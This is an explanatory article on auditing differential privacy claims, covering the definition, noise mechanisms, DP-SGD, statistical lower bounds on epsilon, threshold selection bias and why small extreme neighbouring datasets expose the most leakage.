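# Tight auditing of differential privacy with small neighbouring datasets

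## What differential privacy promises and what an audit measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. A computation meets the standard if its output would have been almost as likely had any one person's record been left out. The definition dates from 2006, and organisations have since used it for the 2020 US Census, Apple's statistics on user preferences and Google's next-word prediction models. A privacy audit tests software that is supposed to meet the standard. The auditor runs the software many times on two datasets that differ in one record, and measures how well the outputs reveal which dataset was used. The datasets sometimes have only three or four records each, and audits on such small pairs often come closest to the limit the mathematics allows.

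In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe differential privacy as a promise from the data holder to each person in the data: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use your data. Their example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may go up as a result, but it would have gone up just the same if that smoker had stayed out of the study. The promise covers the effect of taking part, but not what anyone can learn about smokers in general.

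### The definition

A mechanism $M$ (the randomised algorithm under test) is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. $S$ can be any set of outputs, such as all published numbers that are 3 or less. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices, with the data held fixed, so the definition requires no assumptions about where the data came from. A deterministic program can therefore meet the definition only by ignoring its data.

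The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. An output can be about 10% more likely on one dataset than on its neighbour at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 times more likely at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 148 times more likely at $\varepsilon = 5$. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small additive allowance. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, show what $\delta$ permits with a program that almost always outputs 0 but, with probability $\delta$, outputs a unique identifier of the whole database. This program is $(0, \delta)$-differentially private, so they suggest thinking of $\delta$ as extremely small, around $10^{-8}$. When $\delta = 0$, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

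### Why a test can refute the promise but not prove it

The definition requires the inequality to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so one pair and one set of outputs that break it are enough to refute the claim. If the auditor finds no such case, the claim may still be false. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) likewise describes a successful audit as evidence of a violation and says that an unsuccessful one never certifies privacy.

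Gilbert and McMillan prove that no finite number of runs can verify pure differential privacy from outputs alone. For example, a program might have one common output and one rare one. On the first dataset, the rare output has probability $e^{-A-\varepsilon}$, for some large number $A$. On the second, a correct version of the program gives it probability $e^{-A}$, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, the most $\varepsilon$-differential privacy allows. A broken version gives it probability $e^{-2A}$ on the second dataset, and the factor becomes $e^{A-\varepsilon}$, far above the limit. Both versions print the common output nearly every time, so telling them apart takes on the order of $e^A/A$ runs. That is about 24 million at $A = 20$, and $A$ has no upper limit.

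A positive $\delta$ makes the problem finite, because the definition then tolerates events that rare. Gilbert and McMillan show that testing a single pair of datasets to a precision of order $\delta$ still takes a number of runs that grows as $1/\delta^2$, or around $10^{16}$ at their suggested value. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that, for pure differential privacy, no procedure that works from outputs alone can guarantee even a disproof. A counterexample would disprove the privacy claim, but no such procedure is sure to find one.

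An audit's confidence level limits how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real violation. In their survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write that when an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured that it holds at some chosen level of confidence. That seems too strong, because the audit may have missed a violation.

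### Neighbours, sensitivity and noise

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has an extra record, so [0,0,0] and [0,0,0,0] are neighbours. Under replace-one adjacency (also "substitute" or "edit"), the datasets have the same size but differ in the value of one record, as in [0,0,0] and [0,0,1]. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so an add/remove guarantee of $\varepsilon$ yields a replace-one guarantee of only $2\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows by a factor of $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$.

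An auditor who confuses the add/remove and replace-one guarantees can report a violation that isn't there. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) attacked privately trained models by swapping one record for another. The leakage they measured exceeded the add/remove bound but stayed within the replace-one bound, as the theory allows. Most software libraries report the add/remove bound, so a user who wants to hide a record's label as well as its presence gets less protection than the reported number suggests.

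Now take a program that publishes the number of records in a dataset. The exact answers for [0,0,0] and [0,0,0,0] are 3 and 4. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the exact answer before any noise goes in, and for this count it is 1 under add/remove. (Under replace-one it is 0, since swapping a record never changes the size, and the program could publish the exact count with no noise at all.)

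The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a sharply peaked distribution whose density at distance $|y|$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|y|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity. On [0,0,0] the outputs centre on 3, and on [0,0,0,0] they centre on 4. At every value up to 3 the first density is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, and from 4 upwards the second is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the first. Between 3 and 4 the ratio moves from one extreme to the other, so these two datasets of zeros reach the limit of $e^{\varepsilon}$ but never exceed it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the output is 3 or less with probability 0.5 on the smaller dataset and 0.184 on the larger, a ratio of $e$. As Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, the noise does not depend on the number of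 records, so comparing a million records with a million and one would give the same ratios.

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the answer is a list of numbers, the sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the change, whereas the Laplace mechanism uses the sum of the absolute changes. For the noisy count, the logarithm of the density ratio at an output $t$ is $(7 - 2t)/2\sigma^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ falls. No finite $\varepsilon$ bounds this logarithm at every output, so the Gaussian mechanism needs a positive $\delta$ to allow for the outputs where it exceeds $\varepsilon$.

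How much noise is enough? The classical formula, valid for $\varepsilon$ below 1, is $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it prescribes more noise than the guarantee requires, and derived the exact condition:

$$\Phi(r/2 - \varepsilon/r) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-r/2 - \varepsilon/r),$$

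where $r = \Delta/\sigma$ is the sensitivity measured in standard deviations of the noise, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For the noisy count with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.9, the classical formula gives $\sigma \approx 5.4$. Put that into the exact condition and the true $\varepsilon$ comes out at about 0.67. The software is fine and the claim is true, but the proof behind it is loose.

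DP-SGD, the standard method for training models privately, applies the Gaussian mechanism at every training step. In ordinary training, each step takes a random batch of records, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters to reduce its error on that record), and moves the parameters along the average. An odd record could have a gradient of any size, so *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) clips each gradient $g$ to $g/\max(1, \|g\|/C)$, which caps its length at $C$. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and updates the model. A separate calculation, called the accountant, adds up the privacy loss across all the steps. Better accountants have let researchers prove a lower $\varepsilon$ for the same training procedure. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) recounts how one accountant first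 brought it below 10 and how later work lowered it again.

### How a correct proof can fail in code

A proof applies to a mechanism as specified, but the program that people run may implement a different one. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes: wrong sensitivity calculations, processing steps that depend on the data when the proof assumes they don't, mistakes in adding up the privacy budget, insecure random numbers, and floating-point arithmetic. They found 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. The US standards institute NIST calls such problems "privacy hazards" in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025).

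Small changes to the noisy count illustrate two of these. Suppose the program publishes a noisy sum, and the proof assumes that every value lies between 0 and 1. If the code doesn't enforce that range, the sums of [0,0,0] and [0,0,0,1000] differ by 1000, and noise scaled to a sensitivity of 1 is too small to hide the difference. Floating-point arithmetic can also break the guarantee. A computer can represent only certain numbers, so the possible values of "3 plus noise" and "4 plus noise" can differ slightly. An output that is possible from only one of the two datasets identifies that dataset with certainty, even if the proof is correct for real numbers.

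### The distinguishing game

Nearly every audit is a version of one game, which *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) writes out as a short algorithm:

1. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets and a rule for guessing between them.
2. A fair coin decides which dataset goes into the mechanism, and the mechanism runs once.
3. The auditor applies the rule to the output and guesses which dataset it was.
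4. After many runs, the auditor counts how often each kind of guess was right or wrong.

Say the auditor's rule for the noisy count is to guess [0,0,0] whenever the output is 3 or less. The true positive rate is the share of [0,0,0] runs in which the auditor makes that guess. The false positive rate is the share of [0,0,0,0] runs in which the auditor makes the same guess, wrongly. Differential privacy ties the two together: the true positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. Turn this around and the observed rates give a floor under $\varepsilon$,

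$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

For the Laplace count with $\varepsilon = 1$ the rates are 0.5 and 0.184, and the floor is exactly 1. (A real auditor has only counts from finitely many runs, and so works with confidence intervals on the rates.)

With add/remove neighbours, guessing the dataset means guessing whether a particular record was in it. Security researchers call this membership inference, and had already studied it as an attack on models with no privacy protection. Auditors often plant the record themselves, choosing one whose presence is easy to detect, and call it a canary. Comparing the output to a threshold is a good attack on a noisy count, but an attacker facing a trained model may have to compute the model's error on the canary, or train a set of imitation models to learn how the canary affects a model.

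Auditors also differ in what they can see. Black-box auditors see only the final output, such as the finished model. White-box auditors also see internal values, such as the parameters after each training step. Pradhan and colleagues distinguish an intermediate hidden-state setting, where the adversary can tamper with the training steps but sees only the final model. These differences don't affect an audit of the noisy count, because there is nothing to see except the published number. They matter a good deal for DP-SGD, because the standard proof assumes an adversary who sees every intermediate model. Annamalai and colleagues explain that the proof assumes this because nobody knows how to prove the general guarantee without it.

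### Reading the result

The proof gives an upper bound on the true $\varepsilon$, and the audit gives a lower bound, called the empirical $\varepsilon$, at a stated confidence. An audit is tight when the empirical $\varepsilon$ is close to the true one and loose when it is well below it. Since the true value is usually unknown, auditors compare the empirical $\varepsilon$ with the claimed one, which is a fair substitute only if the proof is itself tight. An audit that typically recovers less than half of the true $\varepsilon$ will pass a program whose true $\varepsilon$ is twice the claimed value.

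An empirical $\varepsilon$ above the claimed value is a violation. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) also tests $\delta$ by holding $\varepsilon$ fixed, deriving a lower bound on $\delta$, and checking whether that bound exceeds the claimed $\delta$. Either violation refutes the claim without locating the fault, which may be in the code or the proof.

If the empirical $\varepsilon$ is just below the claimed value, nobody can improve the analysis much, because the leakage that the proof allows really happens. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, used this to settle a question about DP-SGD. Audits of finished models had kept giving values well below the proven one, and some researchers conjectured that hiding the intermediate models gave extra privacy in general. Annamalai built an artificial loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that encodes the information from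 every step in the final model. The empirical $\varepsilon$ then matched the theoretical one, so hiding the intermediate models does not give extra privacy in general. Annamalai left out confidence intervals to get the closest estimate, which suits a question about the proof better than a search for bugs. Even a close match is evidence only about the pair of datasets tested, and another pair could still trigger a bug.

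A result far below the claim is the hardest to interpret, and with the noisy count it can have three causes. The attack may be weak. Moving the threshold in the Laplace example from 3 to 3.5 makes the auditor guess right more often, about 70% of the time instead of 66%, but reduces the lower bound from 1 to 0.83. The pair of datasets may be a poor choice. If the program counted ones instead of records, [0,0,0] and [0,0,0,0] would both give 0 plus noise, and no attack could tell them apart. Or the proof may be loose, as with the classical Gaussian formula, where even a perfect audit of the 0.9 claim would give only 0.67. The auditor can't tell from the result alone which cause is responsible. When Jayaraman and Evans audited DP-SGD in 2019, they found a large gap between the leakage they could measure and the guarantee. Two years later, *Adversary Instantiation* closed the gap by using white-box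 access and datasets built to be as revealing as possible, which showed that most of the gap came from the earlier attacks and datasets and very little from the proof.

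## From counted errors to a lower bound on epsilon

The lower bounds so far were computed from exact probabilities, but an auditor has only counts of the runs on each dataset and of the wrong guesses. Turning those counts into an empirical ε takes some algebra and some statistics, and several well-known audits have made mistakes in the statistics.

### Limits on the two error rates

Let $D$ and $D'$ be neighbouring datasets, and let $S$ be the set of outputs for which the auditor guesses $D'$. The false positive rate is $\alpha = \Pr[M(D) \in S]$. The false negative rate, the share of $D'$ runs in which the auditor guesses $D$, is $\beta = \Pr[M(D') \notin S]$.

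The true positive rate is $1 - \beta$, so the limit from the distinguishing game reads $1 - \beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$. The definition also covers all the outputs outside $S$, with the datasets swapped, which adds a second limit, $1 - \alpha \le e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$. Rearranged, the two show how small the errors can be:

$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \alpha + e^{\varepsilon}\beta \ge 1 - \delta.$$

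For example, at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a rule with equal error rates must be wrong at least 27% of the time. Annamalai and colleagues' survey of auditing also gives the converse, that a mechanism is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if the limits hold for every neighbouring pair and every $S$. Error rates are therefore enough for an audit in principle, given the right pair and the right $S$.

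Solving each limit for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \alpha}{\beta}.$$

For the noisy count with Laplace noise and $\varepsilon = 1$, suppose the auditor now uses the mirror image of the earlier rule and guesses [0,0,0,0] whenever the output is at least 4. By symmetry, $\alpha$ is again about 0.184, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The left-hand formula gives 1, as before, and the right-hand one gives 0.49. Both are valid lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, so the auditor keeps the larger.

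### Allowing for luck

An auditor who put the observed error frequencies straight into these formulas would overshoot the right answer about half the time. The safe course is to replace each rate by an upper bound, $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$, since more errors of either kind mean less evidence of leakage. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, an audit of programs that generate synthetic data, write the result as

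$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1 - \bar\alpha - \delta}{\bar\beta},\ \ln\frac{1 - \bar\beta - \delta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}.$$

(The same bound appears in Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, both with error rates and with the probabilities of an output set, though the printed formulas there lack the logarithm.)

The usual upper bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the auditor sees $k$ errors in $n$ runs, it is the rate $\bar p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only 2.5%:

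$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

This uses the exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid at every sample size, as Chadha and colleagues point out. Textbook approximations based on the normal curve break down when errors are few, and few errors are just what a good attack produces. The 2.5% is the upper half of a two-sided 95% interval. Each bound comes out too low with probability at most 2.5%, so both hold together with probability at least 95%, and the empirical $\varepsilon$ inherits that confidence. All of this requires the runs to be independent of one another. (A program that reuses its random seed breaks that condition, and the privacy guarantee with it.)

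For the noisy count, typical results would look like this:

| Runs per dataset | False positives | False negatives | $\bar\alpha$ | $\bar\beta$ | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 184 | 500 | 0.209 | 0.531 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 5,000 | 0.192 | 0.510 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 18,394 | 50,000 | 0.186 | 0.503 | 0.98 |

Here the true $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the pair and the event are both optimal, so the whole shortfall comes from statistical uncertainty. The shortfall shrinks about threefold for every tenfold increase in runs.

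How much sampling uncertainty lowers the empirical $\varepsilon$ also depends on how common the event is. "Output at least 6" has probability 0.068 on the larger dataset and 0.025 on the smaller. The ratio is still $e$, so this event would work just as well if the probabilities were known exactly. But 1,000 runs per dataset would give only about 68 and 25 hits, and the empirical $\varepsilon$ would drop to 0.37.

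When $\delta = 0$, counting correct guesses can give a higher lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from the same number of runs. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) describes a version of the repeated-run audit in which the auditor need not guess every time. Pure differential privacy limits the chance that a guess is right to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 73.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$. For the noisy count, the auditor could guess the larger dataset when the count is at least 4, guess the smaller when it is at most 3, and pass in between. Over 2,000 runs, with a fair coin picking the dataset each time, the auditor would make about 1,368 guesses and get about 1,000 right. The 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success rate is then 71.1%, which converts to an empirical $\varepsilon$ of about 0.90. The method that fixes one event gets 0.81 from the same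 number of runs, because it uses only one end of the distribution.

### The most an audit can report

Even if the attack makes no errors, the auditor can conclude only that the error rates are small, not that they are zero. With no errors in $n$ runs, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^n = 0.025$, so $\bar p$ is about $3.69/n$. For 1,000 runs per dataset, that is 0.0037, and the formula gives $\ln(0.9963/0.0037)$, or about 5.6. No attack on any pair of datasets could yield a higher bound from that many runs. Annamalai and colleagues call this limit the maximum auditable ε.

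The largest lower bound an audit can report grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, so raising it by 1 requires $e$ times as many runs. Reaching 10 requires about 81,000 error-free runs per dataset. Assuming no errors is generous, because a mechanism whose $\varepsilon$ really is 10 does cause some. With Laplace noise tuned to $\varepsilon = 10$, the error is a noisy count of 4 or more on the smaller dataset, which happens about 23 times in a million. With a million runs on each dataset, the auditor would typically report a lower bound of 9.6.

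The ceiling can hide a bug. Annamalai and colleagues scored their attacks on 2,000 runs in all. One program they audited, an old version of the DataSynthesizer library, had a true $\varepsilon$ roughly twice the claimed value. At claims of 1 and 2, the audit measured 2.03 and 3.92, which revealed both the bug and its approximate size. At a claim of 4, it detected the bug but could not measure its size. At a claim of 10, it detected nothing because the claim was above the ceiling.

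### Borrowing the shape of the normal curve

Certifying a large $\varepsilon$ takes many trials because the leakage that determines $\varepsilon$ often occurs in very rare outputs. The general formula makes no assumptions about the mechanism, so it reflects only the leakage that appears in the counts. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) observed in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that an auditor who knows the shape of the noise can infer the rare outputs from the common ones, much as a few dozen height measurements can be used to estimate how many people are over two metres tall.

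For Gaussian noise the relevant guarantee is Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP. It requires that telling the two datasets apart be at least as hard as telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with unit variance. Put a threshold at $z$ between those two normal distributions. Then $1 - \alpha = \Phi(z)$ and $\beta = \Phi(z - \mu)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. Invert both and subtract, and $z$ cancels, leaving $\mu$. With upper bounds in place of the rates,

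$$\mu_{\text{emp}} = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \bar\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar\beta).$$

To convert $\mu$ to $\varepsilon$, the auditor fixes $\delta$ and finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies Balle and Wang's exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism, with $\mu$ replacing $r$, the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation.

Suppose the noisy count has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $\mu = 2$, and at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the true $\varepsilon$ is almost exactly 10. With the threshold halfway between the two answers, at 3.5, each kind of error has a rate of 15.9%. In 1,000 runs per dataset, the auditor would typically count 159 errors of each kind, giving $\bar\alpha = \bar\beta = 0.183$. The μ-GDP formula then gives $\mu_{\text{emp}} = 1.81$ and an empirical $\varepsilon$ of 8.8, while the general formula gives only 1.5 from the same counts. More runs would hardly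 help the general formula at this threshold, because its bound levels off at 1.67. To reach 10 with the general formula, the auditor would need to use the event "output at least 6", which happens about three times in 100,000 runs on the larger dataset and once in a billion on the smaller.

Nasr and colleagues found a gap of the same order when they audited DP-SGD on a worst-case dataset. The general formula became tight only at 100 million observations, while the μ-GDP formula was tight at 1,000. With the μ-GDP formula, 22 error-free runs per dataset are enough to allow an empirical $\varepsilon$ of 10, whereas the general formula needs 81,000.

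The saving depends on the mechanism's errors following the Gaussian curve, which they do not under Laplace noise. In the noisy count with Laplace noise and $\varepsilon = 1$, a threshold of 4 gives $\mu = 0.90$ and a threshold of 3.5 gives 1.03, although a Gaussian mechanism would give the same $\mu$ at both. Worse, a $\mu$ of 0.90 converts, at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.9, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that a correct program has nearly four times its stated $\varepsilon$. This happens because the conversion assumes that extreme outputs follow the normal curve, where the ratio of probabilities grows without limit, but under Laplace noise the ratio never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$.

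Annamalai and colleagues therefore used the general formula for PrivBayes, a synthetic data generator built on Laplace noise, saying that the Laplace mechanism does not satisfy μ-GDP. Strictly, any mechanism with a finite pure $\varepsilon$ satisfies μ-GDP for some large enough $\mu$. But no μ-GDP guarantee closely describes the leakage of Laplace noise, and the step from $\mu$ to $\varepsilon$ is invalid without one that does. An auditor can still test a claim about $\mu$ without any assumption about shape, because a program that satisfies μ-GDP must stay within the Gaussian limit at every threshold.

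When DP-SGD uses random batches, the noise is Gaussian, but the canary is included in a batch only by chance, so the resulting mixture no longer has a Gaussian trade-off curve. Nasr and colleagues computed the curve numerically or, when looking for bugs in the noise, put the canary into every batch to make the curve Gaussian again.

### Choosing the event on other runs

Every calculation above fixed the event before counting. For the noisy count, theory determines which event to use, but for a trained model the auditor has to choose it. The attack gives each run a score, and the auditor sets the threshold above which a score counts as a guess of $D'$. Trying every threshold on the scored runs and reporting the largest resulting $\varepsilon$ would mean choosing the event after counting.

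Choosing the threshold that gives the highest lower bound on the same runs invalidates the confidence level. With a threshold fixed in advance, a 95% lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time. The highest bound from many thresholds is partly due to luck, so it can be too high more often. If an auditor ran twenty independent tests of a correct program that exactly meets its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. Results from different thresholds on the same runs are correlated, so the increase is smaller in practice. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) re-analysed earlier audits in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* and found that, without correction, the lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bound up to four times as often as the stated confidence allows. Valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% smaller than the published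 ones.

They argue that the error went unnoticed because most audits are loose, so even an inflated bound falls far short of the claimed epsilon and arouses no suspicion. The error is particularly dangerous for tight audits, where a small inflation is enough to make a correct program appear to violate its claim or a decent audit appear perfect.

The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on some runs and count errors on others. Annamalai and colleagues ran each generator 10,000 times. They used 6,000 runs to train the attack (where it needed training), 2,000 to choose the threshold, and the last 2,000 to count errors. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026), which audits two widely used generators, also used 10,000 runs, with 4,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the threshold and 4,000 for counting errors.

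Splitting the runs leaves fewer for scoring. The alternative is to score on all of them and widen the intervals to cover every threshold tried, for example with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of thresholds. Neither method is always better. With 1,000 runs per dataset on the Laplace count, setting half aside for selection lowers the empirical $\varepsilon$ from 0.81 to about 0.72, and a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds lowers it to about 0.66. With only a few thresholds, the correction would give the higher value.

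Nasr and colleagues write that a bound computed on the same observations used to choose the threshold is "technically not valid", but they compute theirs that way, following what they call common practice. They argue that because $z$ cancels, as shown above, every threshold gives the same $\mu$ under μ-GDP, so there is little to gain by choosing. This is true in the limit of many observations, but in a finite sample the estimates at different thresholds scatter around the true $\mu$, and picking the largest gives an overestimate.

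Finite samples can also make the bound too low. Ganev and colleagues found that choosing the threshold with the largest estimated $\mu$ on the selection runs sometimes gave an extreme value, and the bound on the fresh runs was then zero. They think this is why earlier audits found no leakage at $\varepsilon = 1$. Choosing the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was much more stable.

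Annamalai and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that auditing research "typically bypasses" computing valid intervals. Of the 45 papers they reviewed, they name six that report no interval and four that search the whole range of thresholds but report an interval meant for a single threshold. They don't give the overall share of papers with invalid intervals. The four include *Adversary Instantiation* and the audit by Nasr and colleagues, which are among the main evidence that DP-SGD's analysis is tight. With very many observations the inflation is probably small, but the confidence levels reported with those results are not reliable.

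Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues introduced a Bayesian method that starts from a neutral prior on the two error rates, updates it with the counts, and reports the $\varepsilon$ below which only a small part of the resulting probability lies. It often gives larger lower bounds from the same runs. But a 95% Bayesian interval expresses belief given the prior, and it need not contain the true value in 95% of repeated audits. Ganev and colleagues, who use a version of the method for $\mu$, acknowledge this. The gain can also be modest. Annamalai and colleagues found that, at 2,000 scored runs, the method raised the maximum auditable $\varepsilon$ by only 0.51.

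### A p-value instead of a bound

A developer who only wants to know whether a program breaks its claimed $\varepsilon$ can test that claim directly. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents such a test for pure differential privacy and reports results on short, simple inputs.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of an event on the two datasets. The claim to refute is $p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_2$. Standard tests compare two probabilities for equality, and here a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is in the way. Ding and colleagues remove it by thinning the counts:

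1. Run the program $n$ times on each dataset and count how often the event occurs, giving $c_1$ and $c_2$.
2. Go through the $c_1$ occurrences and keep each one with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$. Call the number kept $\tilde c_1$.
3. Compare $\tilde c_1$ with $c_2$ by Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether one proportion exceeds another.

The thinned count behaves exactly as if the event had probability $p_1/e^{\varepsilon}$ in each run. If the program is exactly at its privacy limit, where $p_1 = e^{\varepsilon} p_2$, then $\tilde c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same distribution. Fisher's test fixes the total $\tilde c_1 + c_2$ and computes the probability that at least as large a share would fall on the first dataset by chance. This probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution (the one for drawing coloured balls without replacement) and does not depend on the unknown event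 probabilities.

The Laplace count, with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, can be tested by running it 1,000 times on each dataset and counting outputs of at least 4. Correct code gives counts of about 500 and 184. Thinning cuts the 500 to about 184, so the p-value is around one half. If a bug halves the noise, the counts are about 500 and 68. Thinning still cuts the 500 to about 184, but the chance of a split as uneven as 184 to 68 would be far below one in a billion if the claim were true.

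Thinning is random, so two analyses of the same runs can give different p-values. Ding and colleagues repeat the thinning and average the results. This steadies the answer at a small cost in rigour, since an average of valid p-values is not always a valid p-value itself. (Twice the average is.)

Their program searches over many events and inputs, ranks them with the same test, and skips events too rare to rank reliably. It then discards the p-values from this search and tests the top-ranked combination on fresh runs.

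A p-value does not measure the size of a leak, so it cannot show whether an audit is tight. The developer can approximate a lower bound by testing a range of $\epsilon$ values and noting where the p-value stops being small. For a correct program that claims $\epsilon = 0.7$, Ding and colleagues expect low p-values at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a rise near 0.7, because the test can hardly distinguish 0.65 from 0.7 with any practical number of runs. The test also does not account for $\delta$. Ding and colleagues warn that it may miss a program that satisfies pure differential privacy except with some tiny probability, so it is unsuitable for checking the Gaussian mechanism or DP-SGD.

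## Why a small, extreme pair of datasets can show the most leakage

An audit can detect only the leakage that its chosen pair of datasets produces, however good its statistics are. The pairs that leak most are often tiny and unlike real data. Extreme values make one record's effect as large as the mechanism allows, and a small dataset has few other records to obscure it. Small datasets also reduce the computation needed for each run.

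### Noise fitted to the largest possible change

The basic argument has four steps:

1. The designer of a mechanism works out its sensitivity $\Delta$ across all possible datasets.
2. The designer scales the noise to $\Delta$. The program then adds the same amount of noise to every dataset it receives.
3. On one particular pair of neighbours, the exact answers differ by some amount $d$, which is at most $\Delta$. With Laplace noise, that pair leaks $\varepsilon d/\Delta$. With Gaussian noise, it gives $\mu = d/\sigma$.
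4. A pair with $d = \Delta$ therefore leaks the full $\varepsilon$. A pair with a smaller $d$ leaks less, and more runs cannot make up the difference.

None of these steps uses the number of records. For the noisy count, $d$ is 1 for every add/remove pair. An auditor who compares 3,000,000 records with 3,000,001 can subtract 2,999,997 from each output and get exactly the two distributions that 3 and 4 records would give. The larger pair only adds computation, since over 10,000 runs the program would read about 30 billion records instead of 35,000.

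Some auditors use small datasets for practical reasons. In their audit of open-source libraries, Cebere and colleagues used test data with few columns to save time and memory. Ding and colleagues kept their inputs to five or ten numbers, partly for speed and partly so that a developer could trace a failing input through the code by hand.

Unusually, every pair is equally revealing for the noisy count. Suppose instead that a program publishes the median of values between 0 and 1, with Laplace noise scaled for a replace-one guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$. Replacing a 0 with a 1 turns [0,0,1] into [0,1,1] and moves the median from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and this pair leaks the full $\varepsilon$. With 1,001 values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the same replacement moves the median from 0.5 to 0.501, and the leakage is 0.001.

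The evenly spaced values leak less because of their spacing, not because there are many of them. With 501 zeros and 500 ones, replacing a 0 with a 1 again moves the median from 0 to 1. For the median, the auditor needs an extreme pair, and a small one takes the least computation.

### When the other records get in the way

Dataset size matters when the other records' contribution to the output changes from run to run. Suppose a program publishes a sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The target record adds exactly 1, and $n$ other records also contribute. An auditor who knows the other records' total can subtract it, so $n$ makes no difference.

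But suppose each of the other records adds a random amount, which changes with every run and which the auditor can't see. Say these amounts are independent and normally distributed, with variance $v$. The auditor can subtract their average and nothing more. What remains acts as extra noise with variance $nv$, so

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + nv}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = 0.25$, the leakage falls quickly:

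| Other records | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 51% |

The last column assumes the auditor puts the threshold halfway between the two average outputs. To notice any difference between the two datasets, the auditor needs about 250 times as many runs with 1,000 other records as with none. Even with unlimited runs, the auditor would only measure the 0.06 more precisely.

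Random batches in DP-SGD come close to this example. If a record enters each batch with probability $q$, and its clipped gradient has a component $g$ in the canary's direction, its contribution in that direction has variance $q(1-q)g^2$. This variance is 0.25 when $g = 1$ and $q = 1/2$. An auditor who doesn't know which records were in the batch can't subtract their gradients.

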